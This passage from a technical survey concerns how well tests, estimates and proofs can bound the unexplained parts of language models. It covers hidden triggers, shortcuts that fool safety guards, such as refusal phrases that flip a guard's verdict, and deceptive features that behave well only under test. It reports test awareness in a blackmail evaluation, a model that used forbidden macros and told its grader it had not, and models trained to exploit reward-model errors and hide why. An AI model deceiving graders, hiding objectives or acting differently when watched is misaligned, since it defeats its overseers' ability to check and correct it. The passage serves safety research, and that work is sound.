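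The average unnamed feature is probably weaker than the average named one. But a bound depends on the strongest unnamed features and on their combined effect, and the evidence that unnamed features are weaker comes from average predictions on ordinary text. Removing a feature that reverses the model's decision on one request in 100,000 would hardly change that average.

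## Inputs that were never tested

A test of 2,000 requests has a 2% chance of including at least one request of a kind that occurs once in 100,000. A developer may handle 100,000 requests in a few minutes. A claim about untested requests therefore needs a statistical limit, an extrapolation or a proof. Published work offers all three, but applying them to the unnamed part of a model is new here. The refusal figures are again invented.

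### What zero failures rule out

Suppose testers draw n requests independently from those that users send, and none gets a harmful reply. If the probability of a harmful reply is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. It equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20/n ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%. For 10,000 tests the limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 harmful replies in a million requests a day. Lowering that number to one a day would take three million tests without a failure.

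The limit depends on how the tests were run. If the judge misses half of the harmful replies, the limit doubles to 6/n. If the 10,000 requests are close variants of 100 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, for which the limit is 3%.

Testers also have to sample the model's tokens at random if it will be used that way. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

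The hardest condition to meet is that the tests resemble actual use. If no kind of request is more than W times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most W times the rate in the tests, and the limit becomes 3W/n for n tests. For example, requests in a rare language might make up one in 100,000 tests but one in 1,000 requests in use. W is then at least 100, and the limit for 10,000 tests rises from 0.03% to 3% or more.

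A trigger absent from the tests makes W infinite. Suppose the model complies with any request containing a particular 12-character code that appears in no test. Ten billion clean tests would give no information about the code, and anyone who knows it could make the model comply every time.

### When an unnamed feature decides some cases outright

Most sensitivity analyses assume that every case may be confounded, but only up to some strength. *Sensitivity Analysis via the Proportion of Unmeasured Confounding* (Bonvini and Kennedy, 2020) instead assumes that a share ε of cases is confounded without limit and the rest not at all. In its example, teenagers who drink have more liver disease, and the study did not record whether their parents smoke. Parental smoking can confound the result only for teenagers who breathe the smoke at home.

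In the refusal test, the model refuses 90% of requests with "harmful request" active and 15% without it. Among unconfounded requests, the feature's effect is therefore 75 percentage points. For a confounded request, the record shows what the model did but not what it would have done with the feature in the other state. Half of the requests have the feature active, so the average effect among confounded requests is at least

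½ × (0.90 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 0.15) = −0.125

and by the same reasoning at most 0.875. The overall effect then lies between 0.75 − 0.875ε and 0.75 + 0.125ε. The interval has a width of ε. It reaches zero when ε is 86%, a number that Bonvini and Kennedy propose as a summary of robustness. At 100% it matches the limits from the data alone, which Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, give as a general formula.

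The 86% assumes that the feature is active equally often among confounded and other requests, and that both groups have the same refusal rates. Without that assumption, 42% is enough. For example, the confounded requests could be 833 of the 850 that the model complied with while the feature was inactive. Among the remaining requests, the model refuses 900 of 1,000 with the feature active and 150 of 167 with it inactive, so the refusal rate is 90% in either case. Bonvini and Kennedy note that their assumption can only make a finding look more robust, so a finding that looks fragile under it is also fragile without it.

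The same idea applies to untested requests. Let ε now be the share of future requests on which an unnamed feature alone decides the reply, and suppose it was inactive in all 10,000 clean tests. In the worst case, every such request gets a harmful reply, so the limit on the failure rate is (1 − ε) × 0.03% + ε:

| Share of requests the unnamed feature decides (ε) | Effect of "harmful request" on refusals, in points | Most harmful replies per million requests |
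|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 75 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 74.9 to 75.0 | 1,300 |
| 1% | 74.1 to 75.1 | 10,300 |
| 10% | 66.3 to 76.3 | 100,300 |
| 100% | −12.5 to 87.5 | 1,000,000 |

A share of 1% hardly changes the finding about the named feature, but it multiplies the limit on harmful replies by 34. A finding can therefore be a very robust explanation of the test results and still offer little protection in use.

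Bonvini and Kennedy stress that ε cannot be determined from the data. Resampling can measure how often the unnamed part changes decisions on tested requests. In the running example, the unnamed part flips the decision in at least one rerun for between 4% and 40% of tested requests, depending on how the 800 flips are spread across them. That share may be quite different for future requests.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

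Testers can sometimes estimate a probability far below 1/n by making the rare event more common. In importance sampling, they draw inputs from an altered source and weight each one by its probability in the original source divided by its probability in the altered one. Suppose a trigger appears in one in a million ordinary inputs but one in ten altered ones. Each trigger counts as 0.00001 of an event. If 1,000 altered inputs contain 100 triggers, the estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need millions of inputs for the same result.

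Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Python code and Spanish words, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They also ran about 4.3 billion inputs per source to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 model runs.

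Two of the methods use gradients to search for inputs that produce the token, then apply importance sampling. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded activation vector near the output into two parts, recombines the parts of different vectors, and counts how many of the billions of combinations would produce the token. It doesn't need any inputs that produce the token. The search methods had the lowest error, and all three methods beat ordinary sampling.

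Some triggers may be too hard to find by searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Recombining activations could in principle work for hidden triggers too, but it assumes the two parts of the activation vector vary independently.

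Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both approaches on the same models. Wu and Hilton had corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Without the correction, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombination tended to overestimate.

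Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into likelier steps. A one-in-a-million event, for example, can be a chain of six steps that each have a one-in-ten probability. The method moves through artificial activation vectors towards those that produce the token. It was usually more accurate than recombination, but some of its estimates were far too low because real activations did not fit the distribution it assumes. Recombination did better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily. An estimate that errs high is also safer for an upper limit.

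Another successor, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), uses no samples. It calculates how the averages, variances and higher-order statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. For some computing budgets, its error was over 100 times smaller than with sampling, and the advantage grew as events became rarer. But the networks had random weights and Gaussian inputs, so these results don't establish that the method works on the structure that training creates.

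Angell and colleagues estimate how likely full-sized chat models are to give a harmful reply to a specific request. They make the model less safe by adding a vector to its activations, collect its replies, and reweight them to match the original model. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The results agreed with those from ordinary sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times as many replies.

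Rewording a request could change the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million. The worst of 25 paraphrases, none written as an attack, raised it to 19%. A low estimate for one request is therefore weak evidence about similar requests.

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason for caution about altered models. The study collected a billion replies from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and tested whether various methods could use little compute to produce realistic examples of seven behaviours, such as swearing, each in reply to three different prompts that rarely led to it. No method was accurate with little compute. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt stopped giving better results after about 100,000 model runs. Training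 on real examples eventually did better, but it required finding those examples first by ordinary sampling. If an altered model rarely produces some forms of a behaviour, an estimate based on its replies will usually be too low.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from many requests instead of studying one. For each request in a test set, they measure the probability p that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by a third, so the forecast p is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

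In one comparison, researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to obtain instructions for dangerous substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

These forecasts depend on the test requests and later requests coming from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ. The forecasts also depend on the line continuing beyond the data. If a request contains a hidden code, the probability may jump from near zero to near 100%, and the ten worst ordinary requests would give no sign of it.

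Wu and Hilton suggest including such triggers by drawing inputs from a source so broad that every possible input has some chance of appearing, however small. The probabilities then become extremely low. If all 48,262 tokens in their models' vocabulary are equally likely, three specific tokens in fixed positions appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, about 100,000 times less often than the rarest outputs in their tests.

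### Bounds that hold for every input

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The simplest kind uses a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving a function's input by a distance r changes its output by at most K × r. If the refusal score has a K of 1.1 and a request scores 2.2, no replacement of the unnamed part that moves the activation vector by less than 2 can bring the score down to zero. This includes replacements that activate features that were inactive in all the tests. With a K of 1,000, the guarantee covers only distances below 0.0022.

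Interval bounds track the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. They are easy to compute but ignore how the numbers are related. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between −1 and 1, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −2 to 2. In a deep network, the bounds lose precision this way at every layer.

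*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how unexplained activity enters such a bound. A crosscoder is a dictionary that rebuilds the activations of many layers from a single set of features. Let e be the largest possible distance between the real and rebuilt activations after a layer. Then

new e ≤ K × old e + d

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant and d is the error that the explanation adds at that layer. If K is 2 and d is 0.01 at every layer, the bound is about 10 after 10 layers and about 10 million after 30. If K is 1, the errors only add up, to 0.3 after 30 layers.

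The error d includes interactions between features as well as inaccurate reconstruction. The proof approximates the input to each neuron by its strongest feature and treats the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of that input. A training penalty raised this to 80% but increased reconstruction loss by 20%. Even so, a proof that relied only on named features would have to add every unnamed feature to d.

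*BlockCert* (2025) similarly combines the errors from approximating a model's blocks. It states that nobody can currently prove a Lipschitz constant of 1 or less for every block of a real transformer over all inputs. Its error figures come from a set of test prompts, so the bound again depends on tested inputs.

### Compact proofs

Running a model on every possible input would prove how well it performs, but this is feasible only for tiny models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model could shorten the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's performance.

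Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy what they attend to. Gross and colleagues used this mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy without running all 16.8 million inputs. For any part of a model they had no explanation for, they assumed the values that would lower accuracy most.

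| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average over models | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation is not exact, and the unexplained remainders accumulate. If 100 remainders each shift a score by 0.1 in a random direction, they typically shift it by about 1 in total. A proof has to allow for all of them shifting the score in the same direction, which gives 10. Larger models have more remainders and more layers to amplify them.

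A guarantee about average accuracy would not rule out a trigger either. A model guaranteed to be 95.3% accurate could still fail on every input of some kind, as long as that kind makes up no more than 4.7% of all inputs. To rule out failure on even one of the 16.8 million inputs, the proof would have to guarantee more than 99.99999% accuracy.

Useful compact proofs for a whole model still appear to exist only for toy models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tried the approach on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, and the bound was informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

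Narrower guarantees exist for larger models. *BlockCert* proves local Lipschitz bounds for selected MLP blocks of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters). *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds on internal mechanisms in pretrained transformers, but each bound holds only in a limited neighbourhood around one input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether part of a model matches a simple program on every input in a declared set, but does not attempt to verify whole language models.

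### Choosing between the approaches

| | Assumes | Costs | Delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Independent tests that resemble use, and a reliable judge | One run per test, or three million clean runs for a limit of one in a million | A 95% limit on the average failure rate, for a model of any size |
| Estimating rare behaviour | The same, and that a search finds the behaviour or that extremes follow a regular pattern | Hundreds of replies per request or hundreds of requests, and often access to the weights | An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, without a guaranteed limit |
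| Proof | A stated set of inputs or activations | Access to the weights, usually a detailed explanation, and computation that grows quickly with size | A guarantee for the whole set, but so far too loose to be useful for whole language models |

Of the three methods, only sampling currently gives a usable limit for a large model, and that limit can fail if the model has a hidden trigger that the samples missed. A proof could help even if it covered only some activations. Suppose a Lipschitz bound guarantees refusal whenever the activation vector lies within a certain distance of a reference vector. The operator could measure how far each request's activations are from the reference vector and send any request beyond the guaranteed distance to a second check. The operator would then know what share of requests the proof leaves uncovered, instead of guessing ε. A trigger that pushed the activations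 beyond that distance would also lead to a check, even if no test had contained it. This combination is a proposal, not a published method, and with current bounds nearly every request would probably need the second check.

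## Whether a bound can rule out hidden shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not the reason for it. If most harmful requests in the data contain words such as "bomb" or "kill", a model can learn to refuse requests because they contain those words rather than because they are harmful. It may then refuse a question about how to kill a running Python program but comply with a dangerous request that avoids such words.

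Shortcuts should be easier to rule out than secret triggers. A model usually learns a shortcut from a cue that is common in its training data, so testers can find or write requests that contain it. A keyword also has the same effect in a test as in real use, while some features may respond to signs of testing. Researchers have published many studies of shortcuts, but using a bound on the unnamed part to look for them is new here. The refusal figures below are invented.

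### Shortcuts in safety classifiers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones. On new requests from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the requests, the share rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had mainly learned how the harmful datasets phrase their requests. They had also learned vocabulary, since they flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions that contain alarming words.

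When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. The shortcut was therefore in the probes, which did not use the more accurate information in the models. Researchers can name a feature "harmful request" on the same kind of evidence, from datasets in which harm correlates with phrasing.

Safety guards, models that check requests and replies for harmful content, also learn shortcuts. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that guards often rely on keywords and perform much worse when the keywords change. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined a training set with 21,286 replies to harmful requests, including 10,651 refusals, none of them labeled "harmful". A guard trained on this set can learn that refusal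 language makes a reply safe, although a reply can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

Feng and colleagues added short refusal phrases to harmful replies and changed nothing else. At least one of three phrases changed the verdict of a guard trained on this set from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the replies. Three unrelated sentences did so for only 0.7%. For two guards whose training data contained more varied safe replies, the refusal phrases changed the verdict about 5% of the time, hardly more often than the unrelated sentences.

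They then searched for the attention heads and neurons behind the shortcut and switched them off, which lowered the average failure rate of seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guard with the 37.7% rate dropped to 2.9%. Its F1 score on unedited replies, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose only from 75.9 to 76.3, so a standard benchmark would hardly have shown the shortcut or its removal.

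### Separating the cue from the reason

A cue can correlate with a label in the data without affecting the model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated way to check whether such a cue affects a text classifier. In one of the paper's datasets, the classifier has to decide, among other things, whether one sentence contradicts another. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears.

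A language model proposes cues as short programs that return true or false for any text. The method then selects examples where the cue is present but the label that usually goes with it is wrong. If the classifier gives that label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, a language model edits the cue out while keeping the text's meaning. The method then measures how far the label's probability falls. With the same training data, nine of ten cues passed these checks in BERT, but only six in RoBERTa. In a sentiment task, none passed.

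To bound the unnamed part, testers could adapt the method as follows:

1. Choose a suspected cue, such as an alarming word, and write a rule for judging harm that does not mention it.
2. Build four groups of requests: harmful and harmless, each with and without the cue.
3. For each request, replace the unnamed part with that of a donor that matches it in harm but differs in the cue.
4. For each group, report the refusal rate before and after, the number of changed decisions, and an upper limit on the share of decisions that change.

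The rule for choosing donors changes the unnamed part's information about the cue and leaves its information about harm roughly the same. If half of the requests contain the cue, a random donor would match the original request on the cue half of the time, which would make the effect look smaller.

Building the groups takes most of the work, because ordinary data contain few requests in which cue and harm disagree. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data that match each category of harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and with similar vocabulary, so that only the intent differs. Testers also need harmful requests without alarming words, which can reverse a result. In *The Illusion of Intent*, safety probes always ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, but they did so less than 10% of the time after telltale words were removed.

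### How an average can hide a failing group

Suppose testers apply this procedure to 2,000 requests, and the model has an unnamed feature that responds to alarming words. This feature determines the reply whenever the named feature "harmful request" is only weakly active.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| With an alarming word | 882 refusals of 900; after replacement, 882 | 70 refusals of 100; after replacement, 20 |
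| Without an alarming word | 40 refusals of 100; after replacement, 90 | 18 refusals of 900; after replacement, 18 |

The total number of refusals is 1,010 both before and after the replacement, so the average effect on the refusal rate is zero. The model also makes the right decision on 1,834 of the 2,000 requests, or 92%. But it complies with 60 of the 100 harmful requests that contain no alarming word, and replacing the unnamed part turns 50 of those replies into refusals.

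Counting changed decisions reveals more than comparing the two rates, but it can still hide large effects in small groups. Half of the decisions change in each of the small groups, but if none change in the two large groups, the total is only 100 of 2,000, or 5%. In general, if the replacement changes a share δ of all decisions, it can change up to δ/s of the decisions in a group that makes up a share s of the requests. A user who sends only requests from such a group would experience that group's failure rate, not the average.

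Testers should therefore make the groups equally large and bound each one separately. With 1,000 requests per group and the 5% error allowance divided among the four groups, a group with 10 changed decisions has an upper limit of about 2%.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The four groups help only if somebody has thought of the cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations of a model's decisions can reveal a cue the user does not know about. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class.

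To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they took images that it had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured the share that the model then assigned to the cue's class. They called this share the spurious score. They classified models scoring above 0.85 as relying on the cue, and models scoring below 0.1 for all three cues as normal.

The study covered three kinds of explanation: maps of the pixels that matter most, scores for concepts that the user chooses, and lists of the most influential training images. When the researchers knew the cue and included it in the images, the maps highlighted the tag and the stripes, but they also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not rely on it. The concept scores could detect the tag and the stripes only if the user included them among the concepts. Neither method detected the blur reliably.

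Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among participants who had not heard about possible cues, the median rating of a flawed model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who knew about the possible cues, only the concept scores lowered the median to 2. These results concern image classifiers and older methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues, in contrast, that some explanations may detect unknown cues.

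Replacing the whole unnamed part can change any unnamed cue, including one that nobody suspects. If decisions change, testers can read the affected requests and look for something they have in common. But if all the tested requests contain the cue, every donor does too, and the replacement leaves it in place.

### Removing a shortcut by reading features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed a shortcut that was undetectable from their training data. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier was 61.9% accurate overall and 24.4% accurate on its worst group.

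Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find 67 features with a large effect on the classifier. They looked at what each feature responds to and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession, many of which detect gendered pronouns or names. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 76.0%, and to 89.0% after they retrained the classifier on the same biased data. A classifier trained on the balanced set reached 91.9%.

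The reconstruction errors, which made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, stayed in the model. Marks and colleagues treat them as separate nodes in their circuits but do not interpret them. Removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model on another task, matching verbs to their subjects.

Nobody could have found a gender cue in the errors by reading feature descriptions, but results on the balanced set suggest that little of the shortcut remained there. The classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time before the edit and 54% afterwards, where 50% would mean no relation. The researchers could remove much of the shortcut without biographies of male nurses and female professors, but they needed those biographies to measure what was left.

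### What a small bound leaves open

If a cue varies among the tested requests, a bound can show that unnamed features change at most a stated share of decisions, both overall and in each group. Even with such a bound, a named feature could be the wrong reason for those decisions.

If the testers describe the keyword feature from the table of refusals and add it to the named part, replacing the rest may change almost no decisions. The bound would then be smaller, but the model would still comply with 60 of the 100 harmful requests without an alarming word. If the feature labeled "harmful request" were itself a keyword detector, the bound could have been small from the start, because the wrong label would have counted the shortcut as part of the explanation.

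*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes how an experiment can seem to confirm the wrong name for a feature. A feature may separate written reasoning from other text only because it responds to words such as "wait", which are common in reasoning. Strengthening the feature can make the model write "wait" more often, and more reflective-looking text may follow, so the feature can be mistaken for one that tracks reasoning. The paper does not rule out features that respond both to such words and to reasoning itself.

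Lin and Liu discuss a related case from Makelov and colleagues. Changing an activation along the direction that seemed to represent a feature had the expected effect on behaviour, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. The effect of the first change did not show that the model normally uses that direction.

The four groups allow a more direct check of the feature's name. If the "harmful request" feature is active on nearly all harmful requests and few harmless ones, whether or not they contain an alarming word, it does not depend on alarming words, though it could still depend on some other cue.

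A bound also does not cover cues that always varied with harm in the data, because the test needs examples of one without the other to separate them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, which a method cannot recover separately if they always change together. Testers can write new requests in which a cue and harm occur separately, but only for cues they have thought of. Reading feature descriptions, as Marks and colleagues did, may expose other cues, but only in the part of the model that people can describe.

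## Whether a bound can rule out deceptive features

A deceptive feature is internal activity that makes a model behave well when the model classifies its situation as a test, and badly otherwise. Someone may have planted it, or it may have developed because training rewarded good behaviour only when someone checked. It needs a detector that separates tests from real use and a link from that detector to the decision, so a model that detects tests but behaves the same way everywhere has no deceptive feature. The refusal figures below are invented, and the checks that use them are proposals.

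The comparison with tobacco fails here because a deceptive feature, unlike Fisher's gene, has a different effect when it is being studied. Testers therefore collect data on behaviour that users will not see.

Car regulators have faced this problem. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the software, but measurements on the road did.

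The formulas for hidden causes do not reveal a deceptive feature either. Suppose an undescribed feature, "being tested", is active on all 2,000 requests in the running example, and the model refuses harmful requests only when that feature is active. The feature is equally common with and without "harmful request", so a = 1, and the bounding factor is 1 for any b. The refusal ratio of 6 therefore needs no correction, and the E-value of 11.5 is correct for the test, but the model would comply with harmful requests in real use, when the feature is inactive.

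### Features that do not vary during tests

Resampling can also miss a feature that marks tests, because every donor has it too. Let q be the share of tested requests on which an unnamed feature is active, and suppose that removing it always reverses the decision. A random donor lacks the feature with probability 1 − q, so at least a share q(1 − q) of the reruns end in a different decision. In the running example, the measured share is 0.04, with an upper confidence limit of 0.049 if the flips are concentrated in a few requests. If q(1 − q) ≤ 0.049, then q is either at most 5.2% or at least 94.8%, and a feature that marks tests falls in the upper range.

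The result of each check depends on how the feature works:

| | "Being tested" supports refusal | "Real use" supports compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Active during tests | Yes | No |
| Donor from another test | No change | No change |
| Unnamed part set to zero | Refusals fall | No change |
| Donor from real use | Refusals fall | Refusals fall |

Testers should therefore take some donors from real traffic. If donors from other tests flip 4% of decisions and donors from real use flip 30%, something in the unnamed part differs between tests and real use and affects refusals. Real requests also differ from tests in length, tone and topic, so this something need not be deceptive. Matching the donors on those traits would remove part of the difference.

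Like the 3/n limit from clean tests, donors from real use give no protection against a trigger so rare that the sample misses it.

### Features with innocent names

A bound on the influence of unnamed features does not cover a deceptive feature that already has a name. Suppose testers correctly describe a feature as responding to "dates after 2025". Later layers may use that feature as a sign that the model is in real use, which the description omits. Testers who checked the description against the model's behaviour would discover this effect only if they combined a date after 2025 with a request that the model should refuse.

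Small error rates add up across a dictionary. If each of 1,000 descriptions independently has a 0.1% chance of omitting a role like this, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Controlling only the named features doesn't let testers ignore the unnamed part. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) found that suppressed behaviour could return through the part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained.

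### Influence spread over many sites

A deceptive feature may also be spread across many sites. Suppose a harmful request has a refusal score of 2.2 in a test, but in real use the unnamed activity at each of 60 sites lowers the score by 0.05. The score falls to −0.8, and the model complies. Replacing the unnamed part at any one site raises the score only to −0.75, so an investigator who tests the sites one at a time never sees the decision change.

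Replacing all 60 features at once would reveal the effect, but it would also combine the damage from every edit, so many of the changed decisions would have nothing to do with deception.

Activity can be readable even when it is spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is encouraging for audits, although nobody had trained those models to hide the facts.

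### Unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Current models already have something like the detector that a deceptive feature needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it in Claude Opus 4.6 using natural language autoencoders, which translate activation vectors into text. One safety test checks whether the model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer is going to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model did not resort to blackmail and its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion of a test, but the text translated from its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

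To measure how common this is, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each reply and had a model grade the text for each token. A transcript counted as test-aware if the model graded any of its 50 texts as test-aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand, and the model's grades matched theirs on 97% of them.

By this measure, awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its replies. The blackmail test was the only evaluation where it mentioned one more than 5% of the time. For comparison, 2 of 50 transcripts from the company's own coding sessions counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

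A transcript counts as aware if at least one of its 50 texts mentions a test, so small errors can change the result considerably. If 0.1% of the texts mentioned a test by mistake, 4.9% of transcripts would count as aware. Results just above 5% are therefore weak evidence by themselves. Experiments that should change measured awareness provide better evidence. On all six evaluations they tried, researchers found that it rose when they shifted the activations towards those of a model told it was being tested, and fell when they shifted them away. When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, measured awareness stayed the same or fell on every one, though several of the differences were within the noise.

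The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model expressed in words. Sampling explains part of the gap. If a suspicion takes up 20 tokens of a 3,000-token reply, 50 random tokens have only a 28% chance of including any of them. But even tokens right next to a stated suspicion had texts that did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare conditions, and warn that 20% awareness does not mean the model sees a 20% chance that it is being tested.

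These measurements cover only whether Opus 4.6 recognises a test, so they do not establish that it behaves worse when it misses the signs of one. A toy experiment comes closer to showing a link with behaviour. Researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

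The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text for one token, converted the difference into a change in the activation, and ran the model again. This produced odd answers more often than a change in a random direction did. An unspoken representation of what earns a reward can therefore influence a decision, at least in this setting, where the behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt.

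A training transcript from another model, Claude Mythos Preview, contains a less artificial case. The instructions prohibited macros, but the model used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Text explanations of the model's activations described the line as a way to mislead a grader, but its written output did not mention this.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers can plant a hidden motive in a model to test whether auditors would find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score replies during training. The training data included invented research describing 52 such errors. They then trained the model to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. Four teams investigated the model without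 knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

Automated auditors did worse at first. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues reported that an AI agent found the root cause in 13% of its investigations, and that combining the findings of many investigations raised the rate to 42%. The agents did better with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the invented research, but an auditor looking for an unknown motive could not count on having such data.

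Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with a newer agent and with tools trained only on general text. Agents that could read translated activations sometimes identified the root cause without access to the target's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They provided features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. An analyst would have given the chocolate feature a correct and harmless name.

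The choice of layer mattered too. Translations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model errors, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual habits. A bound at the later layer would have missed the activity that explained the behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap audited finetuned models in November 2026 by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The finetuned models included some with backdoors, some that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and some that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours and the neurons behind them. It also suggested that finetuning reuses neurons' existing functions, so a neuron may gain a role in a hidden behaviour while its old description stays accurate. The method needs the original model, and it may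 not reveal a motive that developed during the first training run, because both versions would have it.

They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through mechanisms that resemble backdoors. Training meant to make a model safer can thus leave it with a concealed ability, which a low score on a test of that ability would not reveal.

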